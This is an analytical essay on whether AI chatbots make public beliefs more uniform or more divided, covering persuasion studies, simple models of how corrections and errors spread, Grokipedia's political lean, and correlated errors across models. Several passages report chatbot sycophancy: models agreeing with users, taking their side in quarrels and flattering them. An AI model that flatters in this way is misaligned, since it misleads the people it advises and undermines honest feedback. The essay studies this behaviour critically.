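Burn-Murdoch reports in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that every chatbot drew people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled people towards the centre-right, which moved most people to the right but moved conservative hardliners towards the middle. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek all pulled people towards the centre-left, by similar amounts. Hardliners on both sides moved towards the middle even when the chatbot knew their politics. The chatbots almost never agreed with claims that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the population as a whole.

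The size of the pull, however, was partly an assumption. The organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026) that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final view as

final view = 0.8 × user's first view + 0.2 × chatbot's view

Suppose 0 is far left and 10 is far right. The formula moves each user a fifth of the way toward the chatbot's answer, so if the chatbot answers at 6, a user at 9 ends up at 8.4 and a user at 1 ends up at 2. If the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, differences between users shrink by a fifth, whatever the topic. If it gives each user an answer halfway between its own position and theirs, the differences shrink by a tenth. They would grow only if the chatbot's answers to different users were further apart than the users' own views. The test therefore measures what chatbots say and doesn't show what people end up believing.

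Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% weight comes from a study of chatbots that researchers had instructed to persuade people, and that even this study doesn't support a shift of that size for everyone. He also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. That seems unfair, since Burn-Murdoch did check what happened when chatbots were given a user's leanings.

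Still, *AI Pandering* (2026), which audited multi-turn conversations about immigration, elections and vaccines, found that ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of them. Both results could be right, because a chatbot can move towards a hardliner's view and still give a more moderate answer than the hardliner would. But it is unclear how much of the moderating effect would remain after months of conversation.

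Moderation is also different from accuracy. Many of the survey's topics are policy preferences, and no measurement can show that a centrist view of taxes is true. The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) points out that "moderate" comes from the Latin for "controlled", and argues that control is AI's real appeal to centrists. The answers about vaccines and elections are better evidence for the accuracy view because people can check those claims against the facts.

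### How quickly a correction spreads

In terms of cultural evolution, copying raises average accuracy if the source is right more often than the learners would otherwise have been. In the town that disagreed about searing, 30% of people start with the right answer. Suppose that in each period a random 30% of people ask a chatbot, which gives the correct answer, and that they believe it. The share of people it has reached after t periods is

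1 − 0.7ᵗ

After five periods, this is about 83%. The share of the town with the right answer rises from 30% to 88%, while belief diversity, D, falls from 0.62 to 0.21.

The correction spreads quickly because one source teaches everybody directly. Suppose instead that one person in a thousand knew the truth at first, and that in each period 30% of people asked a random neighbour. Even if an informed neighbour always convinced them permanently, only about 0.4% of people would know the truth after five periods. It would take 31 periods for that share to pass 83%.

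The 83% figure depends on everyone being equally likely to ask. If half the town had a 55% chance of asking in each period and the other half had a 5% chance, the average would still be 30%, but the correction would reach only 60% of people in five periods. If everyone was equally likely to ask but believed the answer only half the time, the correction would convince 56% of people.

For politics, 30% may also be too high. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a survey of 2,499 British adults taken just after the July 2024 general election. In the previous four weeks, 9% had used a chatbot for political information and 54% had used television. At 9% per period, a correction would reach 38% of people in five periods. More people use chatbots now, but *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people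 will still follow little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult.

A new error spreads just as fast. If everybody was right about something until the chatbot started to get it wrong, 66% of people would be wrong after three periods. If the company then fixed the chatbot and people kept asking at the same rate, 11% would still be wrong five periods later. However, someone who thinks she already knows the answer has little reason to ask again. If the people who were wrong had only a 5% chance of asking each period, 51% of the town would still be wrong after five periods. A chatbot may therefore spread an error to people who are curious about a question faster than it can correct it afterwards.

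### When the experts are wrong

Williams concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that AI might reduce the diversity of views, according to another article in Hvylya. He compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago, which would collect facts and explain them to citizens and policymakers. He thinks Lippmann was naive to trust that experts would serve the public interest.

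One reply is that the public is wrong more often than the experts. Suppose 60% of people are right about each question, while an AI is right about 90% of questions. If 30% of people consult the AI in each period and adopt its answers, average accuracy rises to 85% after five periods. But on the questions the AI gets wrong, the share of people with the right answer falls from 60% to 10%. People hold fewer false beliefs on average, but almost everyone is wrong about the same questions.

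Those shared errors are hard to correct, because somebody has to doubt them first. For much of the twentieth century, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. In the 1980s, the Australian researchers Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers. Had chatbots existed in 1975, they would have explained the old theory to anyone who doubted it, including young doctors who might otherwise have tested it. Vox also warns that convergence could make experts' honest mistakes harder to detect.

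The economist Lionel Page expects AI to make experts easier to challenge. In *Power to the laypeople!* (2026), he argues that experts have "intellectual market power" because laypeople find it hard to judge their claims or compare them with others. His example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted the drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 and often cited his own status when questioned. Raoult's first study did not randomly assign patients to treatment, and its final analysis left out several treated patients with poor outcomes. His second study had 80 treated patients but no control group. Few people could have spotted these problems in 2020. When Page recently asked ChatGPT about the studies, he got a clear answer in plain English.

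This example shows that AI can help people check one expert against the rest of the field. Raoult disagreed with most other experts, and they were right. Checking the consensus itself is harder, because a chatbot learns about it from the experts' own publications. A user can still ask how many trials there have been, how large they were and whether anyone has repeated them. Those would have been good questions to ask about ulcers. AI's effect on dissent therefore depends partly on whether people ask for the evidence or only for the conclusion, and partly on whether experts keep finding things out for themselves.

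### Who decides what the AI teaches

If a chatbot can spread a correction quickly, its owner can use it to spread anything else just as quickly. Matthews gives an example of an owner's influence from television. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting against racial segregation on buses. A few years later, Smith could say the same things without trouble because the mood of the country had changed. An owner can hold back a view for a while, but in this case the public had other ways to learn about it.

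Roper fears that people have merely exchanged the owners of the media for the owners of AI, who he thinks have no interest in confronting powerful people with the truth. He notes that Google has begun testing a feature that rewrites news headlines without the publishers' permission. In the worst case Vox describes, an authoritarian government would make the major AI systems support its version of events.

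Defenders of the accuracy view reply that owners have found their chatbots hard to steer. Smith points out that Musk has tried hard to make Grok less "woke", yet Renault and colleagues found that it corrected Republican posts more often than Democratic ones. A misguided update in July 2025 made Grok call itself "MechaHitler", and people noticed immediately. Brookings, an American think tank, tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that most had not changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted.

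Grok was the one clear exception. It also pulled to the centre-right in Burn-Murdoch's test. Together, these results suggest that a company's choices can change a chatbot's politics, even if the result isn't exactly what the owner wanted. The "MechaHitler" episode shows only that people notice crude interference. A slight slant on a single question would be much harder to spot, since each user sees only the answers she receives.

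Researchers can look for such a slant by asking chatbots the same questions repeatedly. Fortune (2025) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of 16 million chatbot responses about elections. Chara Podimata, who co-wrote the study, wants this kind of monitoring at every future American election. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, says his optimism depends on competition and transparency that give companies little central influence over their models' output.

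### A teacher that half the town distrusts

People who think a chatbot is partisan may not ask it questions or believe its answers. Page accepts that language models can lean left on economics and liberal on culture. He attributes this to training text written by educated professionals and to companies' later training of the models. Brookings found openly partisan chatbots on conservative social media sites, though these chatbots performed unevenly.

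A correction could divide people if only some of them trust its source. Suppose everyone in a town holds the same false belief. Half the town trusts the chatbot, and each person in that half has a 30% chance of consulting it in each period. The other half never consults it. After five periods, 83% of the trusting half know the truth, compared with nobody in the other half. Accuracy in the whole town rises from zero to 42%, but D also rises from zero to 0.49. If trust in the chatbot follows party lines, the parties now disagree about something they used to agree on.

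There are some signs that the real split is less sharp. Another essay in UnHerd mentions evidence that the American Right is making more use of AI. Conservatives on X can also ask Musk's chatbot, which contradicted him about Renee Good. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two trials with representative samples of Americans in which chatbots reduced polarisation over immigration and the war in Ukraine. In one of the trials, the effect lasted a month. But people in a trial talk to whichever chatbot the researchers give them. If partisan chatbots improve, each side could choose one that agrees with it.

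## The view that beliefs stay varied or split

If each political party had its own chatbot, a country might end up with two sets of beliefs. AI would make people more alike within each camp and push the camps apart. Some researchers also doubt that a single chatbot would make everybody think alike, even if everybody used it. People might instead go on inventing, reinterpreting and setting themselves apart, as they did under earlier technologies.

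A single figure for a country's belief diversity can't distinguish these outcomes. For example, a country might have two parties of equal size, with 60% of party A and 40% of party B answering yes to some question. The table shows what happens if everyone then consults an AI and 90% of its users end up giving its answer.

| Source of the answer | Yes in party A | Yes in party B | D within each party | D in the whole country |
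|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| One AI for everybody | 90% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| A different AI for each party | 90% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.50 |

When each party has its own AI, the country as a whole looks as varied as before, but each party has lost more than half of its internal variety. A test of these views therefore has to measure diversity both within groups and between them.

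### Large losses and small gains

Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento who co-wrote *Machine culture*, thinks the history of globalisation is a useful guide to how AI may affect culture. *Nature* published his view on 1 September 2026 in a feature on AI and sameness, which 刘 (2026), in *AI与人*, summarised for China's *Science and Technology Daily*. He points out that some large-scale measures of variety, such as the number of languages, have fallen, while new small-scale cultures keep appearing. If AI continues this pattern, countries will become more alike, but each will contain more small groups that differ from one another.

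Cheaper production is one way beliefs could stay varied. Quillette (2026) gives the example of software that costs ten million dollars to develop and needs a million customers to break even. If AI cuts the cost to a tenth, the software can break even with a tenth of the customers. By the same logic, a small church or a fishing village could afford its own textbook. But a hundred such textbooks might still contain mostly the same claims if the same chatbot drafted them.

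*A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) accepts that AI makes knowledge more uniform within each specialised field, but argues that this knowledge comes in consistent pieces, which people can more easily combine across fields. Variety would then fall within each field but might rise overall. The paper says this depends on how people use AI, since they combine nothing if they simply accept the default answer.

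It is hard to say whether such gains would make up for the losses. Linguists can count languages, but nobody has a comparable count of small new cultures. An online community with its own slang also doesn't replace what people passed down through a lost language.

### How people rebuild what they learn

Cultural attraction gives a more theoretical reason to expect variety. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, describe a disagreement over how beliefs pass from one person to another. Some researchers treat transmission as mostly faithful copying, so that selection can work on the copies. Others think that people recreate a belief each time, using what they already think. In this second view, beliefs drift towards versions, called attractors, that fit people's existing ideas.

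Suppose that people in one town lean towards being 80% sure that searing seals in the juices, and people in another lean towards 20%. A chatbot tells both towns that the claim is almost certainly false and gives it a 5% chance. Each listener keeps 70% of what she hears and fills in the other 30% from her town's leaning:

belief = 0.7 × what she hears + 0.3 × her town's leaning

Those who ask the chatbot directly end up 27.5% sure in the first town and 9.5% sure in the second, which narrows the gap from 60 points to 18. But if each listener passes her belief on to somebody else, people at the fifth link are 67% and 17% sure. The gap is back to 50 points, and the chatbot's answer has almost no influence left. Iterated learning produces the same drift towards learners' own leanings, which here differ between the two towns.

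The example also shows that attraction offers little protection when an answer passes through few people. The gap reopens because the answer passes through many, and a dominant teacher shortens such chains. If everyone can ask the chatbot directly, and ask again whenever they forget, most people get the answer straight from it.

Attraction can also make groups more alike if they share attractors. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* notes that more than 500 cultures have stories about a flood, and treats this as a sign that human storytelling tends towards certain plots, though real floods and contact between cultures could also explain some of the similarity. Acerbi's research page, *AI*, lists an experiment in which language models showed human-like biases when they passed material along a chain. If models and people drift towards the same kinds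 of content, AI would reinforce shared attractors. Differences would survive mainly where groups start from different assumptions, as they do in religion and politics.

### Standing apart from the machine

People also want to be distinctive. 刘 calls this wish the source of culture's resilience, and reports that more and more people avoid words and phrases that sound like AI so that readers won't mistake their writing for a machine's.

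So far, the evidence on writing mostly goes against this view. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that when language models polish people's writing, differences in its complexity shrink by 21–50%. 刘 also describes a study in which Indians and Americans wrote with an AI autocomplete tool. Writing within each country became more alike, and the Indians began to sound more like the Americans. Descriptions of Diwali, the Indian festival of lights, came out bland and generic.

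These findings concern style more than belief. The polished texts kept their core content, so two people could express opposite opinions in equally smooth prose. The wish to be distinctive may also affect style more than factual beliefs. Someone can set herself apart by avoiding a fashionable phrase, but she gains little by disbelieving a chatbot about the boiling point of water. The wish to be distinctive probably matters more for beliefs that signal group membership.

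Groups can stay different even when nobody wants to be distinctive. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes a model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in which each person has a list of cultural traits. People copy traits from each other, and are more likely to do so the more traits they already share. Nothing in the model pushes people apart, yet it usually ends with several separate cultures, because people with nothing in common don't influence each other. By contrast, *Institutions and Cultural Diversity* cites earlier models of social influence in which a single culture is inevitable once everyone is connected.

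A chatbot weakens the protection in Axelrod's model, because it answers people even when they have little in common with the people who wrote its training text. But they still have to believe the answer. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that people form their political beliefs within families and other groups, and seldom through private reflection. On that account, after a chatbot persuades someone in private, the people she meets can still influence what she believes.

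Acerbi's view is easy to defend after the fact, because one can always find a new subculture somewhere. A fair test would choose the groups and questions in advance, for example by following towns, professions and religious communities as they adopt the same AI. His view would be wrong about beliefs if the groups' answers grew more alike and too few new groups appeared to compensate, even if music and slang stayed varied. A more specific test of the attraction argument would have people retell a chatbot's answer several times in groups that started with different beliefs. If the answer stayed close to the original across those groups, people would be copying it rather than rebuilding it.

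### Print, markets and bureaucracy

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) also look to history, but they are less confident that beliefs will stay varied. They argue that large models are best understood as a technology for using what other people have learned, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that treating them as intelligent agents is a mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

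Markets and bureaucracies work by producing summaries that leave a lot out. A price lets a buyer respond to a shortage of beef without knowing what caused it. But the omissions can do harm. Before the 2008 crisis, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the problems behind the crisis were building up. Large models summarise human writing in a similar way, so it is important to know what they leave out.

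Long before AI, the sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would make life uniform, while the philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that trade would expose people to other ways of living. Farrell and colleagues give a technical reason to fear that Weber's outcome is more likely with AI. Developers train models to reproduce text accurately on average, so the models tend to do best on common situations and worst on rare ones. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) adds that models could preserve today's norms and biases by reproducing them worldwide and so shaping the text used to train later models, though it leaves the effect on diversity an open question.

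Farrell and colleagues also see an opportunity for developers to build several models that represent different perspectives and have them debate one another, or to use models to find connections that no single person would notice. But they don't expect this to happen by itself. People had to work to establish the editors, peer review and libel law that made print less harmful. *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture*, from Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, suggests that even someone who thinks algorithms can make art may worry about how their commercial spread affects human culture.

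The historical comparison has two weaknesses. Print made it easier to become an author, so the number of teachers grew, whereas a chatbot also makes it easier for everybody to consult the same teacher. And unlike a printing press, AI sometimes makes discoveries. The thesis therefore makes no firm prediction about diversity within or between groups. It implies that the outcome will depend on who builds the models and what rules they follow, so it would count against the thesis if similar systems had the same effect under very different rules.

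### Advice that takes your side

A chatbot could divide people without any political intent, by agreeing with each of them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 leading models agree with users. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases, although readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong.

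They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or a critical chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after flattery than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

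| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly affected either outcome. Participants rated the flattering replies better, trusted their source more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". A company that trains its models on users' ratings therefore has little reason to remove the flattery.

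If both people in a quarrel consulted such a chatbot, each would probably come away surer of being right. But Cheng and colleagues studied only one side of each quarrel. They also left out a neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people less sure. The conversations were about personal conflicts, where, unlike in politics or questions of fact, there is often no outside evidence to consult.

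For factual beliefs, flattery may change people's confidence more than their answers. Suppose one cook is 70% sure that searing seals in the juices and another is only 30% sure. Each consults a chatbot three times, and each time it agrees with her. She treats every reply as independent evidence, twice as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. The first cook ends up 95% sure that searing works and the second 5% sure. D is unchanged because the cooks still disagree, but it would now take evidence eight times as strong to change either cook's mind. Treating repeated replies as independent evidence is also the mistake that drives lock-in, but here each cook locks in her own belief.

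Personalisation can also make people more conventional. The computational social scientist Sandra Matz told CBS News (*AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*) that AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences". Leek (2026), in *Temperature Zero for Culture*, uses data on London shopping streets, hit songs and films to argue that more personalisation has led to more sameness. An assistant might give a vegetarian and a hunter different recipes, but give every vegetarian much the same one. That would reduce diversity within each type of person but not between types.

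If flattery divides people, those who start on opposite sides should be further apart, or at least surer of themselves, after months with the same assistant than similar people without one. If they moved closer together, that would count against the claim. Burn-Murdoch's simulated conversations are already some evidence against it, because hardliners got more moderate answers even from chatbots that knew their politics.

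### An encyclopedia with a point of view

People could also divide by choosing AI products that suit their politics. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk has called "Wokepedia".

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For each sentence, a text classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between these two probabilities across its sentences. One Grokipedia sentence says that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion, and calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier estimated that this sentence's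 author almost certainly supports conservatives, and estimated the opposite, also with near certainty, for Wikipedia's plainer sentence about the same law.

For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the difference between Grokipedia's lean and Wikipedia's was on average

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

where ideology is a score based on the politician's votes, from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. A conservative with a score of 0.5 has a biography that leans further right on Grokipedia by 0.18. For a liberal at −0.5, it leans further left by 0.05, and the shift changes direction at about −0.3. Grokipedia's lean rises about twice as steeply with ideology as Wikipedia's does. Koch and Posztos found no extra shift for Republicans in races where Musk's political organisation had spent money. They suggest that the model may write about each politician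 in the voice of that politician's supporters.

This differs from flattery because every reader gets the same text. It could make the parties seem further apart even to people who share a source. But the classifier can't tell an author who takes sides from one who describes a politician's positions, so Koch and Posztos may partly be measuring how much Grokipedia writes about those positions.

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four language models rate the neutrality of articles about 1,394 members of governments around the world. Overall, the models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. All four rated Grokipedia as more biased, though the gap was smallest for Grok. The percentages mean little, since DeepSeek's model rated 87% of all the articles as neutral and Claude only 25%.

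The two studies don't fully agree. Vlahos and colleagues found that Grokipedia portrays politicians on the economic right more favourably and socially liberal ones less favourably, which looks more like favouring one side than widening the spectrum in both directions. The studies used different samples and measures. A classifier could rate an article as liberal because it describes a liberal's positions at length, even if the article is unflattering.

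For now, Grokipedia is too small to split a country's beliefs. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, cite an estimate of 6.7 million visits in June 2026. They also cite a March analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers and roughly 25 million of Wikipedia. If these were the only two sources and citations measured their shares of learners, the effective number of teachers would be 1.03. As of early August, DiResta and Robertson could find no article that had changed since late April, and couldn't tell whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had given up.

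Biased articles also don't show that readers' beliefs have split. To test whether they have, researchers would need to follow people who choose partisan AI products and compare them with similar people who don't. The claim of a split would fail if both groups answered factual questions the same way, or if supporters of all parties kept using the same few chatbots.

### One AI per country

Governments have more power than a website to decide which AI people use. If each country put its own model into its schools and public offices, countries would resemble villages that each have their own teacher. Beliefs would be uniform within each country but differ between countries, and each country could lock in its own errors.

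Vlahos and colleagues warn that any government or company with enough computing power can now produce a large reference work quickly, and could use it to promote an ideology. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, make this easier. Koch and Posztos cite research in which further training shifted models' political leanings. But a union or a religious community could also adapt an open model, so open models might equally produce the small-scale variety that Acerbi expects.

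Some national projects aim to protect diversity. Zuckerman (2025), in *Gramsci's Nightmare*, a talk at the University of Copenhagen, praises Apertus, an open Swiss model that is 40% non-English, with a particular focus on Romansh and Swiss German. He would also like a model built around Māori language and values. The organisation Te Hiku has collected more than thirty years of Māori audio, but he thinks this is probably too little to train a large language model with current methods. National models may therefore protect the differences between states better than those between small peoples.

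A single international model might not remove national differences. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, found that this depends on the topic. Models' judgements of uncivic behaviour hardly varied between countries. On personal and bioethical questions, they clustered around values typical of rich Western democracies, but on political violence they became more spread out. A national model would presumably make the most difference on questions of personal morality, where an international one pulls everybody towards Western views.

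Separate national models might have a benefit. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, strong boundaries between groups protected the variety that cultural improvement depends on, and different AI teachers would create a kind of boundary between countries. This would help only if people in one country could still notice and adopt what worked better in another.

There is little direct evidence on any of this. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, compare ChatGPT with the Chinese chatbot ErnieBot and note that most research on AI's cultural biases covers only Western models. The prediction of national blocs would fail if people in countries with their own models still grew more alike across borders. It would also fail if the models gave much the same answers, for instance because their developers had trained them on similar text.

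## Do AI systems give the same answers and make the same mistakes?

Two AI systems can keep their users' beliefs different only if they give different answers. If all systems give the same answers, a country with ten chatbots has in effect one teacher. It also matters how much a single system's answers vary between users.

### Counting what models claim

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the variety within single systems. They asked 27 language models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. The models came from OpenAI and from three families that anyone can download: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Every model answered the same 200 requests on each topic, such as a request for an essay, once from memory and once with passages from web search results. This produced 1.7 million answers.

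Another language model split the answers into about 70 million claims, and a program then grouped claims with the same meaning. Two claims have the same meaning if each follows from the other. "Searing browns meat" and "meat turns brown when you sear it" would go into one group. "Searing browns meat and dries it out" would go into another, because the first two claims don't imply that searing dries meat out.

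The effective number of claims is

exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …))

where each p is the share of claims in one group. If all groups are equally common, this is simply the number of groups. In the town where opinions on searing split 50%, 30% and 20%, it is 2.8. The measure resembles the effective number of teachers but gives more weight to rare items. Because larger samples turn up more rare claims, Wright and colleagues trimmed the samples until each covered about the same estimated share of its source's full range.

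Newer models were generally more varied than older ones in every family except Qwen. This is evidence against the idea that AI answers are steadily narrowing. But no model was as varied as a plain web search. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, while the top 40 Google results averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. (The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than search, but as a percentage of the search figure the gap is about 16%.) The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample often captured a smaller share of the claims available from search than the models' samples captured of theirs.

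Giving the models search results made their answers much more varied, raising the average from about 940 effective claims to about 1,600. Larger models were less varied, averaging about 190 fewer effective claims than medium-sized models, while small models averaged about 220 more. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same claims.

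These figures describe what a whole population might come across, since hardly anyone asks a chatbot 200 questions about K-pop or reads 40 web pages on it. They also don't measure whether the claims are true. A model that invents facts makes more distinct claims than one that gets them right, so some of the small models' variety may be errors. And if every chatbot reads the same top search results, each one's answers could become more varied even as the chatbots grow more alike.

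The variety was also uneven between countries. Wright and colleagues took topics specific to eight countries and compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the countries, and the local-language articles significantly more for none. So an English-speaking user who asks about another country's history will tend to get the version that English speakers already tell.

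### Different models, similar answers

Two chatbots could each make thousands of different claims, yet both could be making the same ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models by giving them 100 open-ended requests from real users and collecting 50 answers to each request from each model. It scored how similar the answers were in meaning, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1.

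When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise phone cases, and two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

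A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request would be. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor and a phone advertisement. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains, but less than the raw scores suggest.

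They also rechecked the best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and the answers seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river and 18.4% to a sculptor, the next most common image, followed by many rarer ones. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) The two-cluster description was wrong, but the answers still agreed a great deal, although time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety, but a user has to think of doing that.

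Neither study collected answers from people, who might also compare time to a river. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites other research that did compare models with people on creative tasks and found that models' answers resemble one another much more than people's do. So the hivemind effect is probably real for creative writing. However, a metaphor isn't a belief, and a reader can enjoy this one without learning anything false about time.

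### How training on preferences narrows answers

Peter and colleagues studied the solutions that models suggest for social problems, which are closer to beliefs. A company first trains a base model to predict text, then trains it further to give helpful answers, partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. Peter and colleagues compared base and further-trained models from eight families. They asked each model for the best or most promising way to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings 50 times each, and sorted the suggestions into 48 topics.

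Further training pushed the model families in a common direction. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times as high for the large trained models as for the small base models. The frequency of such answers rose by a smaller factor. If 10% of the base models' answers had mentioned renewables, for example, 83% of the trained models' answers would have. Mentions of social and political change and of alternative economic systems became rarer. On poverty and homelessness, training shifted answers towards universal basic income and retraining workers, and away from reforms of pensions or landlordship.

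Many of the prompts limited answers to the single best solution in one sentence, which probably exaggerates the loss of variety. A model that always picks renewables might still list economic reform if someone asked for ten ideas. The models' answers also differed on some topics. Training made the eight families less likely to mention nuclear power, but the low-cost commercial models in the same study mentioned it much more often. A model specialised in climate questions stayed closest to the base models' range of topics.

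The mathematics of preference training explains how a slight preference among raters can become a near-uniform answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) analyses the case of two possible answers, A and B. If a share p of raters prefers A, ideal training of the usual kind gives

odds of A after training = odds of A before × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1 ÷ β)

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the base model gives answers A and B half the time each, and 60% of raters prefer A. If β is 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds of A over B become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time and B only 2%, although 40% of raters prefer B.

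Models from different companies may also narrow towards the same answer because raters everywhere have similar tastes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which raters tended to prefer the more typical of two answers, the one a base model was more likely to write, even when both were equally correct. If so, companies could train their models towards the same familiar answers without sharing any data.

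Further training doesn't always reduce variety. The same paper found that training a model on example answers, without ratings, can leave it less varied or more varied than the examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites research finding that preference-trained models are more varied than models without that training when only high-quality answers are counted, so some of the variety that training removes is just bad answers.

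### What a model keeps when it retells a story

Models also keep some kinds of content more than others when they summarise. In 2023 Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield tested this in five experiments with ChatGPT, using stories that psychologists had earlier given to people. As in the children's game of telephone, the model retold a story, then retold its own version. Much as people had, ChatGPT favoured negative, threatening and social content, details that fit gender stereotypes, and things that are biologically impossible. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think such content is common in the training text.

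Models trained on similar text may favour the same content, but an experiment with one model can't confirm this. Whether they do affects how much information is passed on. Suppose two chatbots each keep half the details of a news story. If their selections are independent, a reader of both summaries gets 75% of the details on average. If both keep the same half, she gets 50%, and the second summary only makes her more confident that she has heard the whole story.

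### How many independent voices?

Agreement on correct answers is harmless, so shared mistakes are a better test of how similar models are. Kim and colleagues analysed 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

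Those percentages show how often two models make the same mistake once both are wrong. A different measure, the error correlation r, shows whether they tend to be wrong on the same questions in the first place. It is 0 if one model's errors reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both always fail together. When n systems have an average error correlation of r, averaging their answers reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent ones would:

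independent voices = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five systems with r = 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent systems (5 ÷ 3.4). Adding more systems hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is about 1.7 here.

Several studies from 2026 measured r among models acting as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had small open models and newer, leading ones choose the better of two replies. The first row of the table shows Kohli's result, and the other rows show results from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* for one set of 400 pairs of replies.

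| Systems | Number | Average r | Independent voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
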